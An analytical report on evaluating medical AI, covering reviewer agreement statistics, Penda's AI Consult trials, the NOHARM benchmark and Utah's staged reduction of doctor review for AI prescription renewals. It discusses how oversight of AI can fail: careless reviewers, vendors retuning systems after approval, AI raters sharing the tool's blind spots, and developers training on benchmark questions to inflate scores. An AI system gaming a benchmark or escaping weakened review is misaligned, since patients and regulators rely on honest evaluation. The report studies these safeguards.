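They agree on 92 answers, but they would agree on almost as many by chance because each calls 94% of the answers safe. If each picked 94 answers at random to call safe, they would on average both say "safe" for 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% of the answers and both say "unsafe" for 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36%, a total of 88.72%.

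Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the reviewers achieved:

κ = (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) ≈ 0.29

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The low value here reflects disagreement about the answers that matter most, since the reviewers agreed on only two of the ten answers that at least one of them called unsafe.

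If Reviewer B had marked every answer safe without reading any, the two reviewers would have agreed on 94 answers, more than they did when B reviewed the answers properly, but kappa would have been 0.

The rule for settling disagreements can matter even more than how often reviewers agree. This chatbot's error rate is 2% if an answer counts as unsafe only when both reviewers say so, but 10% if one reviewer is enough, and a vendor could honestly report either figure.

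Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how common unsafe answers are. If the reviewers had agreed that 46 answers were safe and 46 unsafe, and disagreed on the other eight, with each reviewer calling four of them unsafe, they would still have agreed on 92%, but kappa would have been 0.84. Comparing kappas from studies with very different error rates is therefore risky.

### What doctors found in Penda's records

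In Kenya, clinical officers provide much of the primary care after three years of training and a one-year internship. Since January 2025, AI Consult has checked their notes in the background at set points in a visit, such as when they enter a diagnosis. It shows green for no concerns, yellow for moderate ones and red for serious ones. A red warning appears as a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge, but she has to judge whether it is right and can leave her decision unchanged.

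Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer credits AI Consult with helping her find a baby's heart defect that she says she would otherwise have missed. Her account shows that the tool can help, but not how often it does.

Korom and colleagues tried to measure that. They randomly split the clinicians within each of 15 clinics, so that 57 had the tool and 49 did not from 30 January to 18 April 2025. They report 39,849 visits in total, but their figures for the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. The doctors, who did not know that the study involved AI, scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The error reductions below are for the main study period, which began on 1 March.

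| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors with AI Consult (95% confidence interval) | Kappa between two doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's history | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 0.26 |
| Tests | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 0.29 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 0.23 |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 0.22 |

The kappas, which measure agreement between raters, were low across the 1,387 visits that two doctors rated, even though the doctors had training, worked examples and regular chances to ask questions. This low agreement makes the absolute error rates doubtful. The published figures imply that the panel found a treatment error in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, but another panel might have reported half as many errors.

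The difference between the groups is more trustworthy because the doctors didn't know which group a visit belonged to, so their inconsistency should have affected both groups equally. Such random disagreement tends to make a real difference look smaller rather than create a false one.

A more serious problem is that the doctors rated only the notes and never saw the patients. By the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult were writing about 600 characters per note, compared with 490 for those without it. A clinician who asked about allergies but didn't write down the answer would probably have lost marks. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore come from better record-keeping.

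OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also rated the visits with the same form. Its ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, much larger than in the doctors' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest this could be because AI Consult, itself a language model, had already been assessing the clinicians' notes.

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, used on-site physicians and laboratory tests to evaluate a similar tool at two Nigerian clinics. This design is stronger because a blood test does not depend on how well a clinician wrote the note. It also costs more, and a clinic network could hardly use it for routine checks.

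OpenAI made the model behind AI Consult, paid for the Penda study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis. Hiding the groups from the raters limits how much OpenAI's involvement could have affected the scores, but an independent test was still needed.

### Warnings left in red

Penda found in its logs that clinicians often ignored AI Consult's warnings. It counted a visit as "left in red" if AI Consult's last response on any part of the visit was red. Penda could count these visits in both groups because the software also ran silently for clinicians without access and recorded the warnings they would have received.

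In the first weeks, clinicians left 35% to 40% of visits in red whether or not they could see the warnings. Penda's staff reviewed the warnings and found them generally sound, so they watched clinicians work to look for other explanations. They found that responses arrived too late when many people used the system at once, and that some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine.

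Penda made the software faster, coached clinicians to write notes during the visit, and told each of them how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% in the group with AI Consult and stayed at 40% in the group without it. However, the clinicians who ignored the most warnings got worse towards the end.

Rewarding people for clearing warnings is risky, because the easiest way to clear one is to do whatever the software recommends. The doctors' ratings provide a partial check on the warnings. The doctors found treatment errors in 68% of visits left in red for treatment, compared with 34% of those left in green, so the treatment warnings identified worse care. The error rate for tests was about 30% whatever the colour, so the test warnings did not identify worse care, and Penda had little reason to press clinicians to follow them.

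Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, two of them about patients who died. One was a young adult with chest pain. AI Consult had produced several red warnings about the patient's heart and lungs, but the clinician did not have access to the software and was not shown them. The other was a baby with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have access. AI Consult had recommended giving oxygen, but the pop-ups did not always appear and Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged warnings, so nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen the advice.

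### How much of the advice was harmful?

Soon after Penda launched the early version of AI Consult in February 2024, its quality team reviewed 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice. In the safety review by Agweyu and colleagues, a larger panel found potentially harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 cases (7.8%) from later that year. At that rate, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly have included at least one such case.

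The two groups probably applied different standards, because the panel also counted minor concerns. It rated only 37 cases (2.5%) as major, and at that rate Penda's team would have had about an 8% chance of seeing none. The count of 37 also depends heavily on who was judging, since one of the 30 reviewers made ten of those ratings.

By the researchers' count, clinicians adopted at least part of the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases (58%), but only 22% of the beneficial advice. The 58% probably overstates the software's influence. When the researchers rechecked the major cases, they found that most involved omissions, such as AI Consult endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. That treatment would probably have stayed in the notes even if the clinician had never read the advice.

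For the later trial, six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the newer version. They rated 91.8% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as at least somewhat unsafe. The clinicians who received the warnings had followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases, and at least 634 of those involved advice they had rated as safe and appropriate.

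At Penda, clinicians seem to have rejected good advice far more often than they stopped bad advice, which makes it harder to defend their power to override the software as the main safeguard. The physicians may have been a little harsh, though, because they had only the records to go on. One clinician in Korom's study complained that AI Consult gave a red warning for injections even when the notes said the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

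### Better notes, similar outcomes

The trial also tested whether patients did better. Between April and July 2025, Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, about half of whom had AI Consult. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same problem, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

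Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI Consult group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

In 2,000 records from the trial, the physicians again gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of clinicians with AI Consult, but patient outcomes did not measurably improve. Perhaps the errors that AI Consult prevented rarely affect patients within two weeks, or the notes improved more than the care did. Clinicians in the trial also received no extra encouragement to follow the advice, whereas Penda had coached clinicians in Korom's study.

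Asking patients how they feel cannot replace either measure. In Korom's study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). The first group may have been content because they had wanted the medicine.

### How NOHARM grades harm

Penda's reviewers judged what had happened in its clinics. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) instead had doctors decide in advance what a good answer should contain, so that software could grade any number of models. They started with 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and altered details to protect the patients. They used eight language models to suggest what a doctor might do in each case, then merged the suggestions into 4,249 possible actions.

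Twenty-nine physicians rated these actions, with three independently rating each one from 1 to 9:

- 7 to 9 means the doctor should do it, and leaving it out could cause mild (7), moderate (8) or severe (9) harm;
- 4 to 6 means the balance of benefit and harm is uncertain;
- 1 to 3 means the doctor should not do it, and doing it could cause severe (1), moderate (2) or mild (3) harm.

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Otherwise it drops a level. An automated evaluator then compares each model's answer with the list and records which harmful actions the model recommended and which necessary ones it left out.

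In the latest version, from 2026, the best system made at least one potentially severe error in 2.9% of cases, and the worst did so in 24.6%. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test. Always recommending no action would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no advice.

Some features of the scoring lower these rates and others raise them. Requiring three physicians to agree must exclude some errors that many doctors would call severe. But Wu and colleagues found their evaluator very strict, because it often counted a step as missing when the answer only implied it. The list of actions also makes omissions likely. In the first version of the benchmark, omissions made up 77% of the models' severe errors, but they would have made up 64% even if the models had chosen actions at random.

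The physicians' agreement looks better than Penda's, but agreement was easier to reach. Wu and colleagues report that the three ratings fell within a three-point range for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 meet that standard, even though those physicians disagree about whether the harm would be mild or severe. The evaluator's kappa of about 0.80 with physicians measures agreement on whether an answer contains a listed action, which is much easier to judge than whether a treatment was wrong.

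Most severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, which a doctor will miss if she checks an AI answer only for false statements, so she also needs a list of what the answer should include. Doctors can introduce omissions too. When 101 physicians wrote plans for NOHARM cases, those with AI help did better on average, but many of them left out appropriate steps that the AI had suggested.

### Why a benchmark cannot replace a review

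NOHARM can help a hospital rule out a weak model before buying it. But the model is only one part of the product a hospital uses, along with its instructions and reference material, the screen and the people reading it. The slow responses and late note-writing at Penda would not have affected a benchmark score.

The questions in NOHARM are also unusually good, because a doctor wrote each one and the researchers added missing details where necessary. Patients leave details out. NOHARM also tests only a single answer, while a real conversation can go wrong over several messages. Wu and colleagues warn against reading their harm rates as the rates in real care.

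Local problems are another reason to review the product where people use it. AI Consult treated an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is not a concern at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. It also read "FGC" in a clinician's notes as "female genital circumcision" instead of "fair general condition". A benchmark based on Stanford's cases would probably not reveal either mistake.

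Developers can also train on a benchmark's questions. Wu and colleagues published 30% of their cases and kept the rest private. To see how cheating would affect scores, they gave two models the published answers. Both scored almost perfectly on the published cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the systems they evaluated showed this pattern.

### When to review again

A clinic needs safety results while it can still act on them, but the review of the early AI Consult came too late to improve that version. It covered consultations from July to September 2024, but Penda did not advertise for reviewers until 30 January 2025, the day it began giving the new version to half its clinicians. The results appeared in March 2026 and are still useful as research.

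In that paper, Agweyu and colleagues argue for continuous monitoring because companies often update their models and a tool's performance can drift. They don't say how often doctors should repeat the review, and neither Penda study compared different schedules. In other projects, Tessa's developers read its transcripts monthly, and the safety board for the AI Consult trial held an early review after the first 1,000 patients. Counting patients makes sense for a new tool, because a busy clinic could reach 1,000 in days and a quiet one might take months.

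Reviewing a chatbot only on fixed dates can leave long gaps between reviews. If a regulator issues a drug warning at a random point in the year, a clinic that reviews its chatbot annually will take six months on average to address the warning. If 20 patients a month ask about that drug, about 120 could get outdated advice before then. With monthly reviews, about ten could, but doctors would mostly be rereading advice that had not changed.

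It would be more efficient to review in response to specific events and fit each review to the event. After a drug warning, a pharmacist can search for every recent answer that mentions the drug. After a new guideline, specialists can recheck the cases it covers. A new model version or prompt calls for reviewing the full set of test cases.

Event-triggered reviews only work if someone notices the event. A clinic has to make a named person responsible for keeping track of guidelines and drug warnings, and it needs the vendor to announce updates, as the Tessa case showed. Reviews on fixed dates are still useful for catching unannounced changes and gradual ones, such as clinicians starting to ignore warnings. A full annual review plus a review after each trigger seems a reasonable starting point, and a clinic could hold full reviews more often if they kept finding problems that the triggers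 had missed.

Software could make frequent checks practical. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes having a panel of language models rate harm, because physicians can't rate enough answers by hand. In Korom's study, GPT-4.1's ratings of history-taking errors agreed with the doctors' ratings slightly more than the doctors' ratings agreed with each other. But GPT-4.1's ratings also showed a larger benefit from AI Consult than the doctors' did, and models may miss the same errors as the tool they are checking. A clinic could run an automated panel every week. At each full review, two doctors could rate a random part of the same sample without seeing the panel's scores.

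## Utah's staged withdrawal of doctors from prescription renewals

An AI tool that does well in its early reviews may need fewer of them later. Utah has written this approach into a contract for an AI system that renews prescriptions. Doctors first check every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, then check every renewal afterwards, and finally check only a small sample.

A chatbot from the company Doctronic has renewed prescriptions for Utah residents since January 2026, for $4 each. It covers about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The law normally allows only licensed professionals to decide whether to renew a prescription, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend state rules so that a company can test a product under supervision, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox.

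### What Doctronic promised

Despite its title, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the contract that the parties signed in October 2025. The chatbot may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed it. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. A request goes through these steps:

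1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label or pill bottle.
2. The software looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national pharmacy database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.
3. The chatbot asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. The AI either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

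The doctors' part in checking the AI's decisions shrinks in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, escalated cases each quarter, and the whole system once a year |

Doctronic also promised to log every decision point and make the log available for review. Pharmacists can see that an AI system issued a renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. Patients can ask for a human doctor at any point, and the chatbot must tell them how to complain to the state before it handles a request. The company sends the state a monthly report with the numbers of approvals and refusals, how often doctors agreed with each, any complaints, and randomly selected excerpts.

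The contract therefore requires a feedback channel and regular review by doctors, both of which the EU AI Act leaves largely voluntary. The complaint route is also better than the one Tessa's users had, because complaints go to someone outside the company. The contract is vaguer about the log, since it does not specify which details count as a decision point or how long Doctronic must keep them.

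### What the state waived

During the contract, Utah's licensing division will not act against Doctronic for practising medicine without a licence if the company keeps to its terms. It will also not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals if she has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. In Phase Three, a prescription could carry the name of a doctor who has never seen the case. The best defence of California's rule on AI-drafted messages, that the doctor who approves a message takes responsibility for it, would not apply to such a prescription.

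Utah normally requires telehealth providers to keep a medical record for each patient and make it available to her. The contract waives this duty for Doctronic's AI. A patient who thinks the chatbot misinterpreted her answer about side effects may find that hard to prove, even though the company has logged the decision. Federal privacy law, which the contract leaves in force, probably still gives her a right to copies of health information the company holds about her, but that right does not require anyone to create a record.

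The state cannot waive federal device law either. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Federal law exempts some software whose reasoning a health professional can check, but that exemption looks hard to claim in Phase Three, because no doctor would see most renewals before the patient took the drug. A pharmacist would handle each renewal and could refer it to a doctor, but the contract does not say that the pharmacist would see the AI's reasons.

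### 250 patients, or 250 renewals in each drug class?

Accounts differ on how long Phase One lasts. Under the contract, it covers the first 250 patients across all drugs, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, gives the same figure. But *Medical Economics* (2026) reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class. The law firm Dinsmore describes a similar rule in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

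The contract is the better authority. Its drug list is divided into nine classes, but the review schedule does not mention the classes, and changing the schedule requires written approval. The per-class rule may be a stricter policy that Doctronic adopted for itself and could drop without breaking the contract.

Requiring 250 reviews in each drug class would be much safer than requiring 250 overall. With 250 patients spread over about 190 drugs, many drugs could reach Phase Two before a doctor had checked more than one renewal, or any at all. The per-class rule would require 2,250 reviews across nine classes and give doctors a reasonable chance of finding problems that affect only one class, such as blood thinners.

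The AI completed fewer than 600 renewals in the first nine months, or about 65 a month. At that pace, 2,250 renewals would take nearly three years, but the contract runs for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more.

Doctors were still checking every renewal in August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the latest firm report of the pilot's phase. In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The AI had probably handled more than 250 patients by the end of September, unless the average patient renewed more than two prescriptions. The state therefore seems either to treat 250 as a minimum or to be following the per-class rule.

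The contract requires doctors to check every case in Phase Two, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of them. If the 10% figure is right, doctors would review about 100 of the next 1,000 patients' cases, and the state would give up most of the evidence it needs before Phase Three.

### The first nine months

In May 2026 Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctors thought 69% of those escalations were appropriate and the rest too cautious. They agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and in the other 9% they wanted more information, such as laboratory results.

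Doctronic has cited a higher figure of 97% agreement. According to Fierce Healthcare, this counts cases in which either the first or a second doctor found the renewal appropriate. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. Out of 100 renewals the AI recommended, the first doctor accepted 91 and the second accepted about six of the remaining nine.

This method can only raise the agreement rate. The second doctor apparently reviewed only the disputed renewals, but might have rejected some of the 91 that the first doctor accepted. The method also counts a request for a blood test as an error by the first doctor, though the request may have been the safer decision. The 91% figure is therefore the better measure of how often doctors were satisfied with the recommended renewals they reviewed. All the reviewers in these results were Doctronic's own doctors.

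Later figures come from Doctronic's reports to the state, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published on 22 October 2026. Patients made 2,317 renewal requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). For 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over safety concerns.

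If the AI had recommended renewal for 72% of all requests, that would have been nearly 1,700 renewals. The 72% probably covers only requests that reached a decision, while many others stopped earlier, for example because the drug was not on the list or the identity check failed. What happened to those patients matters because the main argument for the project is that people go without medicine when a renewal is too much trouble, and patients who gave up halfway through the chat may still have needed their medicine.

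If the 13 disputed renewals came from the fewer than 600 that the AI completed, both doctors objected to more than 2%, which could be a worrying share. The reports do not establish how serious the concerns were. Earlier in the year, Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as carrying at most "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page about the project. The office also reports there that an outside security test found potential weaknesses to deliberate misuse, which the office considers unlikely to harm ordinary users.

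Doctronic has also reported no adverse events. But in Phase One, a doctor can stop a bad renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, so this result reflects the work of both the AI and the doctors, and is little evidence of what would have happened if the AI had worked alone. Some adverse events might also be missed. For example, a patient who fainted because her dose had become too high might never connect the fainting with the renewal, or never report it.

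### What a clean record would show

If doctors found no dangerous renewals in 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, by the rule of three. After 1,000 cases with none, it could be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a service that issued 10,000 renewals a month would issue 30 dangerous ones, and Phase Three reviewers who checked 5% to 10% of renewals would see two or three of them.

Sampling by percentage works even less well at Doctronic's current size. With 65 renewals a month, a 5% to 10% sample is three to seven cases. A 10% sample would total about 80 cases over a year, and finding no dangerous renewals among them would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%. Until the service grows, the state would learn more by requiring a fixed number of reviews, such as 100 a month, which at the current pace would cover every renewal.

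The limits also apply only to the version that doctors reviewed. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after doctors called some escalations too cautious. The extra approvals would be the kind of cases that the earlier version escalated, so its record would provide very little evidence about them. The company also hopes to add drugs, including injectable diabetes drugs. The contract lets the state change the rules or cancel the project, but does not require doctors to resume full review after an update.

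Michelle Mello of Stanford, who wrote the *JAMA Health Forum* commentary, calls this risk "scope creep", according to TechTarget. Once an organisation accepts an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it considerably without facing the same scrutiny.

### Legion Health's agreement thresholds

Doctronic's contract lists agreement between doctors and the AI as a benchmark but sets no minimum. In April the state's licensing officials wrote that the AI must show "consistent safety" before Phase Two, which leaves them to decide what meets that standard.

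A second contract, with Legion Health, specifies how often doctors must agree with the AI before their review is reduced. Legion's AI renews only psychiatric drugs that patients take long term, such as common antidepressants, and excludes antipsychotics and controlled substances. According to a summary by the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out and must agree with the AI on more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out and must agree on more than 99%. If both thresholds are met, doctors then review only a monthly random sample.

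Legion can therefore have at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. Doctronic's AI would have failed the first stage, because doctors would dispute about 22 of 250 renewals at 91% agreement, and seven or eight even at 97%. The comparison is a little unfair to Doctronic, because its AI handles many more kinds of drugs and the two companies may count disagreements differently.

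Numerical thresholds are an improvement because the company knows in advance what it has to achieve and officials can't quietly lower the standard. But the first stage is a fairly weak test. An AI system that doctors would agree with on 97% of cases in the long run still has about a 13% chance of getting four or fewer disagreements in 250. Such a system would almost certainly fail the second stage, but by then patients would be receiving renewals before a doctor had checked them.

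The thresholds also treat all disagreements alike. An AI system could pass with nine potentially fatal errors in 1,000 renewals and fail with ten disputes over whether a blood test could wait a month. A separate limit for serious errors would fix this.

Careless review is a harder problem because it makes the AI look better. Cigna's doctors, who signed denials in batches, would easily have passed a 99% agreement test. A raw percentage also includes agreement due to chance, which kappa corrects for. A company that employs the reviewers and needs 99% agreement has a reason to prefer reviewers who rarely object.

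### When the reviewer sees only what the AI collected

The published results measure whether doctors found a renewal appropriate "based on the AI's gathered information", as TechTarget puts it. A doctor can therefore notice when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from the patient's answers, but is much less likely to notice something the AI never learned.

A patient who takes metformin for diabetes might have kidneys that have recently got worse. The pharmacy database shows that she collects her tablets on time, and she tells the chatbot that she feels fine. Her last kidney test result is in her own doctor's records, which the AI cannot access. The AI approves the renewal, the reviewing doctor agrees, and the case counts towards the agreement rate. If 50 of 1,000 patients had a hidden problem like this, the AI could reach 99% agreement while at least 4% of its decisions were wrong.

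The AI's own escalation rules wouldn't help such a patient either. In a *JAMA Internal Medicine* commentary that Nonalgorithmic quotes, Jaiswal and colleagues write, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." They note that public documents don't show that Doctronic's AI can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. A pharmacist might supply some of the missing information. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a comment that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but the AI can't. This would help only if a busy pharmacist took the reading.

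Utah could measure the problem by taking a random sample of renewals, giving a second doctor each patient's full record, and counting how often the doctor would have decided differently. If the patient agreed, the doctor could also phone to check whether the chatbot had missed anything. Each review would take much longer than rereading the chatbot's summary, but Utah would learn more from a few hundred of them than from thousands based only on what the chatbot collected.

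### The medical board's demand for suspension

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the project immediately. They had learned of it only after it had started. They wrote that each renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because the dose may need changing or a new side effect may have appeared. Patients who keep renewing without reassessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

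The state refused the next day. Officials answered in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the project was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the project before launch and suggested many changes, and they invited the board to help examine the agreement and escalation rates.

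This is a reasonable argument against stopping Phase One, if the doctors are checking carefully. It doesn't address the board's objection to the later phases, in which renewals would go out without a doctor's prior approval. It also depends on a doctor who reviews the AI's recommendation doing as well as one who makes the decision herself. In the simulated inbox test, doctors missed most of the planted errors, and nobody has published a similar test of Doctronic's reviewers.

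The board's position also has a weakness, because it compares the AI with a careful reassessment that many patients do not get. According to the state, covering doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. If the AI asks every patient about side effects and drug interactions, it may sometimes do more than the doctor would have. Nobody knows how often this happens, because no one has published a comparison of Doctronic's renewals with ordinary ones.

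Other doctors have mostly asked for tighter oversight. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and keep doctors in charge. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* summarises a journal article whose authors see possible benefits in carefully defined settings, particularly if easier renewals help people with chronic disease keep taking their medicine.

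Relations between the board and the state have since improved, at least formally. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, told Fierce Healthcare that they had set up a joint working group. But Perrone reported in July that none of the five AI specialists who oversee the project was a doctor. Doctronic's contract called for sharing its benchmark results with the medical board, so the state should have involved the board from the start.

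### Should the AI have to see the patient's record?

Critics had complained that the AI could not see patients' medical records. The state took up this question in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which it issued in May. The office considered three options:

- require Doctronic to obtain the patient's record, or give her a free video appointment, before the AI could renew anything;
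- require Doctronic to recommend one of these, but let the patient decline and record her reason;
- change nothing.

It chose the second. It argued that many clinicians, including those in emergency departments and telehealth services, already renew drugs without a full record. Utah pharmacists can also provide an emergency supply without the prescriber's approval. A strict requirement might shut out patients who have no regular doctor, about 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate.

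The office acknowledges that this comparison has limits, since an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know her. It also concedes that missing information matters most in the treatment of chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's AI is for.

The office's argument about access is less convincing. Under the strict option, a patient without a regular doctor could still have used the service by taking the free video appointment. The requirement would mainly have affected people who refused both a regular doctor and the video appointment, or who had no practical way to make a video call. Some of them might have gone without their medicine, which can be dangerous, but the office did not estimate how many.

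The office also reasoned that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list in the contract includes metformin, and elsewhere in the memorandum the office says kidney function is relevant to that drug. Nonalgorithmic names two other listed drugs that need blood tests for safe use, levothyroxine for the thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure.

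The other main reason was that doctors review every renewal in Phase One. This protection is temporary, and even now the doctors may lack the same records. The softer option may be acceptable while doctors review every renewal, but the state should reconsider it before Phase Two.

For some riskier drugs, the office proposed much stricter rules. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. Patients on the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, and any worrying answer would send the case to a doctor. They would also need current laboratory results, a doctor's visit after about 90 days and a doctor's review twice a year.

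These proposals make more sense than reducing review after a fixed number of patients, because success with one drug is a poor reason to stop checking another. For example, the AI may have renewed many allergy tablets correctly, but a blood thinner can still cause a fatal bleed.

### Independent review

The project began with little information about how well the AI worked and no plan for an independent evaluation, according to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, in which Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute summarizes Mello's commentary. The state has since started its own review. Nonalgorithmic reports that ten volunteer clinicians are conducting it rather than an official auditor.

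Volunteers are still an improvement on doctors who work for the company. The task is also manageable, because at five minutes per renewal, ten people could read 600 renewals in about five hours each. But unless they can see the patients' records, they will be missing the same information as Doctronic's reviewers. The state also needs to publish how often the volunteers disagree with those reviewers, since frequent disagreement would make the earlier agreement figures hard to trust.

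In October 2026 Utah expanded its health AI programme. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists Nolla and August AI as new participants and reports that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the new pilots include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and that the programme now has outside evaluators. Health systems that hold patients' records could make it much easier to check whether the AI missed something important.

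### Who answers for a wrong renewal?

When a doctor wrongly renews a prescription, the patient knows whom to hold responsible. The doctor could lose their licence and usually has an insurer that can pay a claim. Jaiswal and colleagues point out that responsibility for an automated renewal could fall on the developer, a doctor who reviewed earlier cases, the state, the pharmacy, or the patient who accepted the terms of service. TechTarget reports that Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, wants a licensing system for AI, with common standards that a product must meet before it can be used in medical practice.

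Doctronic's terms of service made the problem worse. The state found a clause under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and another that capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient paying $4 a month would have paid $24 over six months, so she could have recovered at most $200, even if a wrong renewal had put her in hospital.

In its May memorandum, the AI office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. At the end of August, Jaiswal and colleagues still described terms that capped damages and required individual arbitration, which keeps disputes out of court. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, and its contract with the state preserves patients' legal remedies. But that provision only prevents the state's waiver from removing those remedies, and may not prevent the company from limiting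 them in its own terms.
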